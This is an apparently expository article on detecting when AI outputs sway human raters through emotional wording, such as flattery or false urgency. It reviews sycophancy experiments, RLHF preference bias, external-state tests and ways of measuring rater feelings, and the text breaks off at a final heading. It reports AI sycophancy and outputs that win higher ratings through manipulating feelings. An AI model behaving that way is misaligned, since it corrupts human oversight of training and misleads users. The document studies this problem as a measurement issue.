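# Detecting when an AI output sways its rater by changing how the rater feels

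## How reading an output can change the person who judges it

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what the systems write. Some raters score single answers, while others read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Companies use these judgments to compare models and to train them. In the usual training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from raters' choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Whatever swayed the raters can therefore affect how the language model writes.

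A *rater* is a person who scores AI outputs or chooses between them, and a *verdict* is the score or choice the rater records. A verdict can depend on the rater's feelings as well as on the quality of the output and a little random noise. The *rater state* is what the rater feels at the moment of judging, including mood, arousal and sense of urgency.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that a rater's state may affect training data. They focus on strain caused by working conditions, and they offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no data yet. Part of their reasoning applies more generally. If raters' states raise verdicts about as often as they lower them, the effects average out over many verdicts, but if the states mostly shift verdicts in one direction, collecting more verdicts won't remove the bias.

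Strain of that sort belongs to the *background state*, the feelings that a rater had before she began to read or that come from working conditions. The *output-induced state* is the part of the rater state that comes from reading the output she is judging, such as pleasure at a compliment or fear at a warning. Because every rater of an output reads the same words, these feelings have a good chance of pushing many raters the same way. They can also differ between two outputs that one rater compares in one sitting, whereas the formal model of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk applies a single state to both.

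A change in the rater's feelings is a problem mainly when she is judging something other than emotional effect, such as whether a piece of advice is sound. A rater who scores a eulogy should probably let it move her, since a eulogy is meant to do that.

### Kinds of feeling and where they come from

Psychologists often describe feelings by their *valence*, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and their *arousal*, which runs from calm or sleepy to excited. *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* gives an example of each combination: excitement is pleasant with high arousal, contentment is pleasant with low arousal, anxiety is unpleasant with high arousal, and lethargy is unpleasant with low arousal. Urgency is high in arousal, but it can be pleasant, as when a bargain is about to end, or unpleasant, as when a penalty is about to fall due.

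Psychologists also distinguish feelings by their source, calling a feeling *integral* when the thing being judged causes it and *incidental* when something unrelated does. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) describes someone walking through a sunny park with an ice cream when a charity worker shows him a photograph of a starving child. Some of what he feels comes from the child and some from the sunshine, and both may influence whether he gives. Output-induced states are integral, and background states are incidental. Västfjäll and colleagues point out that the two usually occur together, although researchers have mostly studied them separately.

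### Feelings as information

*Feelings-as-Information Theory* (Schwarz, 2010) sets out one influential explanation of why feelings change judgments. When people evaluate something, they in effect ask themselves "How do I feel about this?" and treat the answer as evidence about the thing. They use this evidence much as they use any other, and they stop relying on a feeling once they believe something irrelevant caused it.

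Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested the idea in 1983. They had people recall and describe a happy or a sad event, which put them in the matching mood, and then asked how satisfied they were with their lives. The experiment took place in an odd little room, and some participants heard that the room tended to make people feel depressed. Sad participants who could blame the room reported about as much satisfaction as people whose mood the experimenters had left alone. Their sad memories were as fresh as anyone's, so the memories themselves can't have been doing the work. What had changed was whether the sadness seemed to say anything about their lives. (The story about the room made no such difference to happy participants, a wrinkle that Schwarz puts down to happy people thinking less analytically.)

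A companion study, which became the more famous of the two, used rainy and sunny days to shift mood. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, notes that the original difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, while an Australian survey with 90,000 observations found about zero effect of weather on life satisfaction and an American sample of a million people found none. Simonsohn adds that this does not make the theory wrong. The large surveys tested whether weather changes reported satisfaction, but they did not measure mood. Still, the rain study should now carry little weight as support for the theory.

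An experiment from 1985, which Schwarz recounts, is closer to a rater's situation because the text itself caused the feeling. All participants received a frightening message. Those who attributed their fear to the side effects of a pill did not change their attitudes, while those who expected the pill to calm them, but felt afraid anyway, responded more strongly than usual. How much the message persuaded participants depended on whether they took their fear as a reaction to it, which suggests that the fear caused much of the effect.

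Raters don't normally have a pill to which they can attribute their feelings. Schwarz observes that people tend to assume their feelings are about whatever they are attending to, and when an output makes a rater feel rushed, that assumption is correct. But she can still go wrong by treating her reaction to the wording as evidence about whether the advice is sound. This is consistent with the theory, which holds that what people conclude from a feeling depends on the question they are answering. The theory also implies that this mistake should be more likely when raters are short of time or motivation, because people then rely more on their feelings, and less likely when they know the subject well.

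Storbeck and Clore (2008), in *Affective Arousal as Information*, propose that people use valence as information about value and arousal as information about importance or urgency. Arousal then intensifies whatever evaluation is already under way. In one experiment they review, aroused people rated positive advertisements as more positive and negative ones as more negative. So a text that arouses its reader won't necessarily be rated higher. Storbeck and Clore also report that the effect appears mainly when people assess their own feelings toward a thing, and less reliably when they rate the thing itself. Raters usually do the latter, so a sense of urgency may not change their scores.

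### The routes from output to verdict

A causal diagram can help show how an output affects a rater's verdict. The output goes on the left, the verdict goes on the right, and an arrow goes wherever one thing changes another. One route from left to right goes through the substance, which includes the facts, the reasoning and the recommendation. A good rater's verdict should depend on these.

An output can also affect the verdict through the rater state. This requires the output to change what the rater feels, and that change to alter the verdict. For example, there is no such effect if a text alarms its readers without changing their scores, or if alarm would change their scores but the text alarms nobody. The background state also affects the rater state, and this effect does not come from the output.

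An output can also change a rater's verdict without changing how the rater feels. Emphatic wording, for example, may make an assistant seem confident and therefore credible, or it may make the assistant seem like a salesman. It may also make a paragraph easier to remember.

Another arrow runs from the substance to the rater state, and it causes most of the difficulty in practice. News of a real deadline makes people feel hurried even when the wording is dry. To measure the effect of emotional wording, a researcher therefore has to hold the substance constant by comparing a *charged version*, which is the output with its emotional wording, with a *plain version*, which has the same substance without that wording.

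Roughly, the *total effect* is the average difference in verdict between the charged and plain versions, the *indirect effect* is the part of that difference that passes through the rater state, and the *direct effect* is the rest. The name "direct" is slightly misleading, since this effect includes credibility, memorability and any other routes, including ones not yet identified.

The two parts can work in opposite directions. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated AI replies at five levels of agreement with the user, from critical to gushing. Moderate validation seemed to increase trust and perceived competence, but excessive validation reduced both, apparently because the AI came across as biased and too eager to please. If gushing replies also please the reader, a gain through feeling and a loss through credibility could roughly cancel,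 and a total effect near zero would hide both.

### Flattering advice and its ratings

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues present the best-known recent evidence that people reward outputs that serve them badly. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with, flatter or validate users too much, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, and registered their analyses in advance.

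In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four, but the AI model GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

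Afterwards, participants rated the reply and their own position. The table shows the estimated difference between the affirming and disapproving conditions, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone also varied | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, stated source also varied | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
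| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In relative terms, people rated the affirming replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality. The same replies left them 25 to 62% more convinced that they were right, and 10 to 28% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. For the imagined quarrels, this can fairly be called worse judgment if one accepts the forum's view of who was at fault. The live chats are harder to assess because nobody had established who was right in those conflicts, and the disapproving chatbot disapproved no matter what the user had done.

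The experiments did not measure how participants felt, so they can't show whether a pleasant feeling caused the quality ratings. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* quotes the psychologist Anat Perry, who wrote a commentary on the study, saying of sycophantic comments that "it makes us feel good." She may well be right, but the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) lists only other ratings after the imagined quarrels and the live chats: trust, participants' own rightness, willingness to make amends, likelihood of returning, and the quality of the response.

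The larger problem is that replies that agree and disagree with a rater differ in content as well as in how they make the rater feel. One reply concluded that the participant had behaved acceptably and the other that he hadn't, with different arguments. Someone who already thinks he was right will find the first reply more accurate, and may rate it higher for that reason alone, without any change in feeling. Cheng and colleagues also found that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is another difference in content. Schwarz had made the general point years earlier that integral feelings occur together with the features that cause them, so either could produce a difference in judgment. Only studies that separate praise from facts can distinguish the effect of feelings from the effect of content.

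In one comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the tone of a close friend while keeping the content. The warmer tone had no significant effect on quality ratings, on belief in being right or on willingness to make amends. This is some evidence against friendly wording as the cause. It is weaker evidence against an effect through feelings, because hearing that one was right may be pleasant in any tone, and the experiments did not measure whether the friendly tone changed how participants felt. Participants also rated the same replies 0.64 points higher in quality when they believed that a person had written them, so beliefs about where advice comes from can change a verdict too.

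There was also no neutral reply for comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as implicitly affirming. So even if feelings did drive the ratings, the gap might reflect readers' dislike of disapproval as much as their enjoyment of praise.

Two other findings make it plausible that an output can sway raters through their feelings, but neither settles the matter. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which flattery from a computer produced both pleasant feelings and higher evaluations, even among people who saw that it was insincere. This leaves open whether one effect led to the other. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.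 Those people were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. Feeling understood is at least close to a feeling, but people gave these reasons after choosing and may have been wrong about them.

### A contract with a closing date

Suppose an AI assistant reviews a contract and recommends signing it. Its answer has two versions, and both give the true closing date. The plain version reads, "The offer closes on 30 June." The charged version reads, "The clock is ticking! The offer closes on 30 June, and then the door slams shut." Each rater reads one version, chosen at random.

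Raters score the soundness of the recommendation from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 within each version. They also rate how urgent the matter feels, from 1 to 9, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

Suppose the charged version raises the rater's felt urgency by 1.2 points on average, and each extra point of urgency adds 4 points to the verdict. The indirect effect is then 1.2 × 4 = 4.8 points. Suppose the dramatic wording also has a direct effect of 2 points by other routes, perhaps because it makes the assistant sound sure of itself. The total effect is 4.8 + 2 = 6.8 points, and about 70% of it passes through the rater's felt urgency.

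The recommendation is equally sound in both versions, so all 6.8 points are error. The shift is about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the charged version will give a higher score than a randomly chosen reader of the plain version only about six times in ten, so no single verdict would look odd. With enough raters, the 6.8 points would show up clearly in the averages, but no one could tell from the verdicts alone how they divide into 4.8 and 2. The scores could be the same if urgency had no effect and apparent confidence added all 6.8 points.

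## Why varying mood and deadlines from outside misses this influence

A company that worries its raters' feelings may affect their verdicts can run an *external-state test*. It changes how the raters feel by some means unrelated to the outputs, then checks whether their verdicts stay the same.

A researcher randomly splits raters into two groups that score the same outputs. One group works as usual, and the other works under a changed condition, such as a timer on the screen or a sad film before the session. The researcher also asks all the raters how they feel, to check that the timer or film changed how they felt (a *manipulation check*). Then she compares the groups' average scores, or how often each group picks one output over another. If she can't tell the difference from chance, the company may conclude that feelings don't sway its raters.

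*The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes experiments in which researchers put people in a good or bad mood and then asked about their work, health and personality. Most participants' moods changed as intended, but their answers changed little or not at all, even after the researchers allowed for people whose mood hadn't changed. Passing such a test is decent evidence that people can describe familiar facts about themselves consistently in different moods, but it doesn't rule out that a text can sway a reader through the feelings it raises.

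Both groups read the same output. If its wording alarms readers, it alarms them in both groups, so comparing the groups can't show how the alarm affected the scores.

### A deadline raises both verdicts

The contract example makes this exact. Verdicts in it follow a simple rule:

verdict = substance + 4 × state + other routes

The state here is felt urgency, rated from 1 to 9. The other routes add 2 points to the verdict for the charged version and nothing for the plain one. Let *u* be the average urgency of people who read the plain version with no timer. Their average verdict is substance + 4*u*. Readers of the charged version feel 1.2 points more urgency, so their average verdict is substance + 4(*u* + 1.2) + 2, which is 6.8 points higher.

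Now suppose the researcher adds an on-screen deadline timer that raises felt urgency by 0.5 points, whichever version people read. Every average verdict goes up by 4 × 0.5 = 2 points. The table shows how many points each average is above the plain version's average without a deadline.

| | Plain version | Charged version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Deadline | 2 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

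An external-state test normally uses only the charged column, because that is the output the AI model wrote. At best the researcher finds the 2-point rise, which is a tenth of a standard deviation and easy to dismiss. She misses the 6.8 points because they are present both with and without the deadline.

If raters choose between two outputs, even the 2-point effect disappears. Companies often analyze such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one output depends only on the difference between the two outputs' underlying scores. A deadline that adds 2 points to both scores doesn't change that difference, so recruiting more raters wouldn't help the researcher find an effect.

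This cancellation requires that the deadline raise urgency equally for both versions, and that each point of urgency always change the verdict by the same amount. Statisticians call a failure of either condition an *interaction*. For instance, a deadline may add less urgency for people who already feel hurried. If the timer raised urgency by 0.5 points among readers of the plain version but by only 0.25 among readers of the charged one, their verdicts would rise by 2 points and 1 point, and the gap would shrink to 5.8. A deadline could also make raters rely more on their feelings, as Schwarz's theory predicts for people who are short of time. If each point of urgency then added 6 points to the verdict instead of 4, the gap would grow to 1.2 × 6 + 2 = 9.2.

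If the deadline and the wording interact, changing the deadline can change the gap between the outputs' ratings. That change shows only how much the deadline alters the effect of the wording, not how large the effect is. For example, the change is 1 point whether the gap falls from 6.8 to 5.8 or from 1 to 0.

### When raters know why they feel rushed

An on-screen countdown is an obvious reason to feel hurried. If Schwarz is right that people stop relying on a feeling once they trace it to something irrelevant, a rater may blame the timer and correct for the feeling. Her verdicts would then pass the test because she had discounted it. She has no such reason to discount urgency that comes from the text, since she is judging the text. She might even blame the timer for all her urgency, including what the wording caused, and the test would then temporarily suppress the effect it was meant to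 find.

The famous demonstration of discounting is the weather study, the second experiment in Schwarz and Clore's *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), in which interviewers questioned 84 people by telephone. As Schwarz and Clore later described in *Mood as Information* (2003), the interviewers pretended to be calling from out of town and asked students how satisfied they were with their lives. They called either on the first two sunny spring days after a long gray spell or several days into a new stretch of rain. They first asked some students, in passing, what the weather was like, and told others that the study concerned the weather's effect on mood.

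Students who had not been prompted to think about the weather rated their lives an average of 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy days. Among students who had just thought about the weather, the difference disappeared because ratings rose on rainy days and stayed the same on sunny ones. If raters behave the same way, a test that uses an unpleasant and visible condition, such as a timer, is more likely to give false reassurance than one that uses a pleasant mood.

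The large Australian survey supports the original result slightly more than Simonsohn's summary suggests. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2012), in *Subjective Well-Being*, used it to follow the same people over several years and matched their answers to the weather close to the hour of the interview. They found a real but very small effect. A day with one standard deviation more sunshine than average raised life satisfaction by 0.012 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Going from the least favorable sunshine, air pressure and wind in their data to the most favorable would raise it by 0.32 points, compared with 1.71 points in the original 1983 result.

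Results from other countries are similar. *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, by Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, found a statistically significant effect in two Canadian health surveys. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a Chinese study of nearly 30,000 people, which found slightly higher satisfaction on sunnier days. Simonsohn also considers whether the original effect was large because Schwarz and Clore had picked unusual days, but the American study of a million people found no bigger effects on unseasonable days.

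The surveys don't test discounting, because they didn't remind some people of the weather and leave others alone. But if weather hardly changes people's answers, the students had little to discount, and with 84 of them in six conditions, each condition had only about 14. The experiments with the odd room and the pill give better reasons to expect discounting in raters.

The surveys also illustrate how a company could pass an external-state test only because its raters' mood barely changed. Simonsohn notes that weather has a tiny effect on mood, and a company that compared verdicts by weather would probably find them alike for that reason. A manipulation check, which measures whether the raters' mood differed between sunny and rainy days, would catch this.

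Feddersen and colleagues also found almost no effect of weather when people answered narrower questions, such as those about their job or health. They suggest that mood can affect answers more when a question is hard and general. A rater who answers "How good is this reply?" may therefore be easier to sway than one who checks whether a clause permits early termination, and results from a test that uses one kind of question may not apply to the other.

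### A bad mood and a fear about one claim

Even a strong feeling that raters don't discount may be the wrong one to test. Schwarz and Clore point out that people are *in* a bad mood but angry *about* something in particular. Because a mood has no obvious object, it easily affects how a person judges other things. People usually know what caused an emotion such as fear or anger, so they are less likely to mistake it for a reaction to something else.

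A rater who fears for her job may keep that fear apart from the contract she is reviewing, but a fear that the offer will lapse is about the very thing the assistant advised her on. So scores that don't change when raters worry about their jobs could still change a lot when the output itself frightens them.

Moods can also change how people read. Schwarz and Clore describe an experiment in which sad participants thought carefully about the arguments in a persuasive message, while happy ones did not. A sad film might therefore make raters more careful, but an alarming answer may not. The mood experiments on work and health have a different limitation. They changed how good or bad people felt but had little effect on arousal. Urgency involves high arousal, so these experiments are a poor guide to the effect of wording like "The clock is ticking!"

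A mood from an outside source may even push judgments in the opposite direction. Västfjäll and colleagues review an experiment in which people rated funny film clips higher after an unpleasant film than after a pleasant one. In another, people who sat in a pleasant room reported more satisfaction with their lives but less with their own housing, perhaps because the room made their dormitory look shabby. If a mood raises some outputs' scores and lowers others', the average can stay the same even though the mood affects nearly every score.

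Outside manipulations also differ from the output's influence in strength and timing. In the contract example, the timer adds 0.5 points of urgency and the wording adds 1.2. A researcher could try a harsher condition, but only within ethical limits. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that studies that induce stress in raters would need ethical review because of the risk of retraumatizing them. A mood from a film is present before the first output and may wear off during the session, whereas fear of a closing date arises at a particular sentence, probably peaks shortly before the verdict, and may be gone by the next item.

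### The number of raters

Where a deadline does shift scores, the shift can be too small to find with an ordinary number of raters. For two equal groups in which each rater gives one score, the usual approximation is:

raters per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ shift)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so when there is no effect, a researcher will wrongly report one one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80%, so she will detect a real shift of the given size four times in five. Scores in the contract example have a standard deviation of 20.

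To detect the deadline's 2-point effect, she needs 2 × 7.84 × (20 ÷ 2)² = 1,568 raters per group. To detect the 6.8-point gap between the charged and plain versions, she needs 2 × 7.84 × (20 ÷ 6.8)², or about 136 per group. The number of raters needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect 3.4 times smaller takes between 11 and 12 times as many raters.

If she runs the external-state test with 136 raters per group, which would have been plenty to detect the effect of the wording, she will miss the effect of the deadline about 87% of the time. Her 95% confidence interval will also extend nearly 5 points either side of her estimate, so a result of "no significant difference" would not rule out shifts well above 2 points. Anyone who reports that verdicts passed the test should also report that interval.

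Many more raters are needed if a company sets deadlines team by team, since people who work together may score alike. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction, which multiplies the required number by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *n* is the size of a team and *ρ* is the correlation between teammates' scores. With their illustrative values, teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, which raises 1,568 raters per group to nearly 33,000. They add that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. Assigning individuals at random within each team avoids most of the problem. Having each rater work both with and without the deadline also helps, because differences in strictness between raters then cancel out.

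### What changed conditions can reveal

External-state tests can still help show whether working conditions affect verdicts, and even simple records of the work can give a hint. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked how often three people gave the same label several times in a row as they labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. The trend was clear for two of the three people. For these two, runs of five or more identical labels also became more common from the fifth batch on, when agreement among the annotators fell most steeply.

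The three raters seem to have stopped thinking about each text, though three is a small sample and long runs are only an indirect sign of fatigue. Still, a comparison of emotionally charged and plain versions could easily miss such a problem, because a rater who isn't paying attention may give both versions the same score.

Deadlines are harder to interpret because they also change how people read. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) cites earlier research in which time limits improved crowd workers' judgments of whether documents were relevant to a search. If a timer makes raters both more hurried and more attentive, the two effects could cancel out and leave the average score unchanged.

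Varying a timer isn't enough to estimate the indirect effect of the wording. In the contract example, a timer that adds 0.5 points of urgency and 2 points to the verdict implies that each point of urgency adds 4 points to the verdict. Multiplying that by the 1.2 points of urgency the wording adds gives the indirect effect of 4.8. But this calculation works only if the timer affects the verdict through urgency alone, and if urgency from a timer affects the verdict in the same way as urgency from the text. The researcher also needs another source for the 1.2, because the timer experiment doesn't measure how much urgency the wording adds.

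There is little direct evidence about raters' moods. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes software that chooses annotators partly by their mood and fatigue, but its tests used simulated annotators. The researchers drew each one's average performance from a bell curve with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 7, and said they had found no research on the right values. They adapted the effect of mood from studies of general productivity, in which one extra point on a ten-point mood scale was associated with about 8% higher productivity. These inputs are reasonable for trying out software, but the simulation can't show that mood changes real verdicts because it assumes that effect.

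The most developed plan for studying raters' states is the audit framework of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. They define a *rater state shift* as a systematic change in a rater's state that lasts over time and comes from the conditions of the work and wider pressures. Their equation for its effect on a whole body of preference data is:

p̄ = p₀ + *f* × δ(*x*)

Here p₀ is the probability that raters prefer one answer to another without such a shift, *f* is the fraction of judgments made in a shifted state, and δ(*x*) is how much the shift changes that probability for a request *x*. The preference that ends up in the training data is p̄. If a fifth of judgments come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, for example from 50% to 53%. These numbers are illustrative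 because the framework has no rater data yet.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. One is that raters will increasingly prefer unconditionally validating answers as they see more distressing material. Testing this would require companies' private records of individual raters. The other four concern the text that AI models produce, and the proposed audit looks for a pattern of strong early validation in answers to 200 prompts, especially those about distress or loneliness. They say that finding this pattern would not show that raters' states had caused it. To show causation, they want either data on individual raters or controlled experiments, such as comparing ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, which would be an external-state test.

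Even a perfect estimate of *f* × δ(*x*) would leave out the influence of an output's own emotional wording. A rested rater with no deadline still reads "then the door slams shut", and her reaction to it is already part of p₀. The framework does allow for distress caused by the material, such as a user's message about self-harm, but that distress comes from the user's request, which is the same for both answers.

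### Comparing the gap across conditions

A researcher can fix an external-state test by adding a plain version of each output, which creates four groups: plain and charged, each with and without the deadline. The difference between the charged and plain groups is the effect of the wording, 6.8 points in the contract example. The difference between the deadline and no-deadline groups is the effect of working conditions, 2 points. Comparing the charged-plain difference with and without the deadline shows whether the deadline makes raters easier or harder to sway.

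All three comparisons use the same raters, but the number needed depends on the comparison. With 68 raters in each of the four groups, 136 people read each version, which is enough to detect the 6.8-point gap if the deadline doesn't change it. Detecting a change in the gap takes far more raters, because the estimate combines the noise of four averages. If the deadline widened the gap from 6.8 to 9.2 points, the researcher would need about 2,180 raters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

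A company with a modest budget would do better to drop the deadline and keep the plain version of the output. Comparing the plain version with the original under ordinary working conditions is enough to measure the total effect of the wording, and changing the rater's mood or deadline cannot replace that comparison.

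## Measuring what raters feel after they read

A researcher has to know what the raters felt to work out how much of the 6.8-point gap between the charged and plain versions is due to the urgency they felt. She must choose which feeling to measure, which instrument to use and when to ask. When to ask is the hardest choice, because asking people about a feeling can change it.

### Which feeling to measure

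Valence and arousal are the safest choice when the researcher doesn't know which feelings an output will cause, since nearly every feeling has some of both. But they can't separate some feelings, such as anger and fear, which are both unpleasant and high in arousal. A rater who is angry at a pushy assistant may report the same valence and arousal as one who is afraid of missing a deadline, and then score the advice quite differently. Questions about named emotions would separate the two, provided the list includes anger and fear.

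An evaluator who suspects a specific feeling should ask raters about it, such as urgency for a contract or feeling flattered for a gushing reply. She will probably have to write the question herself and try it on a few raters first. "How urgent does this feel to you right now?" comes closer to measuring the rater's state than "How urgent is this contract?", since a rater can calmly answer that the contract is very urgent.

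A text can be flattering without its reader feeling flattered. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed an eight-item questionnaire through three studies with 877 people, who read conversations between a user and a chatbot. Readers rate, for example, whether the chatbot "showed excessive flattery" or seemed eager to please. This is a sensible way to measure how flattering a text is. But the readers, like many raters, were watching someone else receive the compliments, and may have felt nothing or been annoyed. They tended to see a chatbot less favorably the more obsequious it seemed, and more favorably when it seemed excited.

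A simple instruction can help raters report what they actually feel. In *Evaluating and Validating Emotion Elicitation Using English and Arabic Movie Clips*, researchers told viewers to rate the emotions they felt, not the ones they were supposed to feel. Viewers scored each of six emotions from 0 (not felt) to 10 (very strongly felt). The researcher should also question the same raters whose verdicts she is studying, not a separate panel, because readers often disagree about what a text makes them feel.

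### Which instrument to use

The Self-Assessment Manikin is a set of cartoon figures. People pick the figures that match how they feel. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) lists 20 feeling words, and people rate each one from 1 to 5.

| Instrument | What it captures | Reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | Whatever feeling the researcher names | One answer contains a lot of random error | Seconds |
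| Self-Assessment Manikin | Valence, arousal and sense of control | Also one answer per dimension, but it depends less on vocabulary | Seconds |
| Two-dimensional grid | Valence and arousal in one click | As for a single question, and some people find arousal hard to judge | Seconds, after some practice |
| PANAS | Positive and negative feeling | Better, because each score combines ten answers | A minute or two, during which the feeling may fade |
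| Skin conductance | Arousal | Good for arousal, but about one person in ten shows no variation | Electrodes, a laboratory and trained staff |
| Pupil size | Arousal mixed with mental effort | Poor unless the lighting is constant | An eye tracker |
| Automated facial coding | Mainly pleasant expressions | Good for smiles, worse for fear and anger, unsuitable for arousal | A camera and software |
| Time to verdict | Speed of judgment | Precise as a timing but ambiguous as a sign of feeling | Almost nothing |

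For the contract, a single question is enough to detect the change in urgency. By the same formula as before, detecting a rise of 1.2 points with a standard deviation of 1.5 takes 2 × 7.84 × (1.5 ÷ 1.2)², or about 25 raters per version, compared with 136 for the verdict. Random error in the answers matters more when she estimates the indirect effect, so asking two or three differently worded questions about urgency would improve the estimate with little extra effort. PANAS is longer but would be a poor substitute, because its words include "nervous" and "proud" but nothing very close to "rushed" or "flattered".

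Rating software usually records how long a rater takes to reach a verdict. A difference in that time is little more than a reason to look further, because a rater who feels hurried may answer faster, while an alarmed one may take longer to reread part of the text.

A big advantage of bodily measures is that nobody has to ask the rater anything. *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* (Winkler and Appel, 2024) reviews skin conductance and facial coding, among other methods. Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly under arousal, often before they are aware of feeling anything. It also responds to novelty, deep breaths and the expectation of a task, and it can't distinguish a pleasant thrill from dread.

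Readers reach a given sentence at different times, a difficulty that film doesn't have. A researcher can get around this by revealing the text a piece at a time and recording how long each piece takes. She could then see whether arousal jumps at "then the door slams shut", although raters don't normally read this way.

Facial coding is cheaper but less suited to this purpose. Winkler and Appel report that the software detects happiness best and does worse with negative emotions, particularly when expressions aren't posed. An apparently angry face may also just be a sign of concentration, as when someone reads a contract. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes a system that watches a reader's face through a webcam and changes an AI's answer partway through if the reader seems confused, frustrated or bored. Schuchert and Holz treat facial reactions as noisy evidence of the reader's state,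 and in their trial with 20 people they also used questionnaires, including the Self-Assessment Manikin.

### Before reading, before the verdict or after it

A question asked before reading measures only the rater's background state. If the researcher assigns versions at random, she doesn't need this question to estimate the average rise of 1.2 points correctly, because the background state will be about the same in both groups. But the question can make her estimate more precise, and it lets her check whether raters who arrive feeling hurried are easier to sway.

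Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, analyze a dilemma in checks of this kind. If a researcher asks the question before people read, it may change how they react to the text, but if she asks afterwards, the text may have changed their answer. They prove that, without further assumptions, researchers can't tell from either order even whether the effect is larger or smaller in one group than in another. They cite one study that found little difference between asking before and asking after, and another that found little difference between asking just before and asking in an earlier survey. But they regard "no priming" as an assumption that each new experiment has to defend.

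The best time to ask raters about the output-induced state seems to be straight after reading. *How much Fear?*, a study of attitudes to wildlife conservation, quotes the standard advice that reports of emotion are more likely to be valid when people are feeling the emotion at the time, and follows it by asking about people's current state. Winkler and Appel warn that one report at the end hides how a feeling rose and fell along the way. This matters less for a rater, because the state that can affect her verdict is the one she is in when she judges. Interrupting her partway through the text would also change the experience.

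Asking raters how they feel right after they read may influence their verdict, which comes next. Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, tested whether such questions change the emotion itself. Their participants did hard mental arithmetic. To make some of them angry, an evaluator who sounded annoyed and incompetent then criticized them. To make others ashamed, an evaluator gave the same criticism in a warm voice. A control group worked alone and received no criticism. Half of each group rated their emotions before and after the arithmetic, while the other half answered questions about technology, such as how often they used a webcam.

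During a memory test that followed, the researchers measured how much blood each person's heart pumped per minute. In the anger condition, it rose only about a fifth as much among people who had rated their emotions as among those who hadn't. In the shame and control conditions, rating made no significant difference. The analysis covered 102 people, with only 17 or 18 in each half of the anger group, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The emotion questionnaire had 24 items each time, and a single question may have a much smaller effect.

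*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied a decision closer to a rater's verdict, which was whether to punish someone for being unfair. Participants saw how one player had split some money with another and could give up some of their own money to punish an unfair split. They made five decisions without being asked about their feelings, then ten in which they first reported how the split made them feel by clicking on a valence-arousal grid, then five more without the question. The 76 participants punished more often when they had to report their feelings first (a difference of 0.29 standard deviations), and they went on punishing somewhat more after the questions stopped.

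To check whether people simply became harsher as the game went on, the researchers had another 66 people answer sums by clicking on the same sort of grid. Their rate of punishment didn't change significantly. The difference between the two groups was significant, but the analysis appears to count each person's ten decisions as ten independent observations, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Punishing a stranger for greed is also more emotional than scoring advice. Some effect on raters still seems likely, but its direction is hard to predict. A rater who notices that she feels urgency might take the feeling more seriously, or might attribute it to the dramatic wording and discount it.

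Asking raters about their feelings after they give a verdict can't influence that verdict, but it may make their reports less accurate. Participants in the punishment game also reported their feelings after each decision, and their mood improved more when they had punished than when they had let the split stand. They were partly reacting to their own choice. A rater who has just endorsed the contract might feel relieved and report less urgency than she felt while reading. Or she might justify her high score by recalling that the matter felt urgent. Reported urgency would then rise with scores even if urgency had no effect on anyone's score.

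### Randomizing the order and leaving some raters unasked

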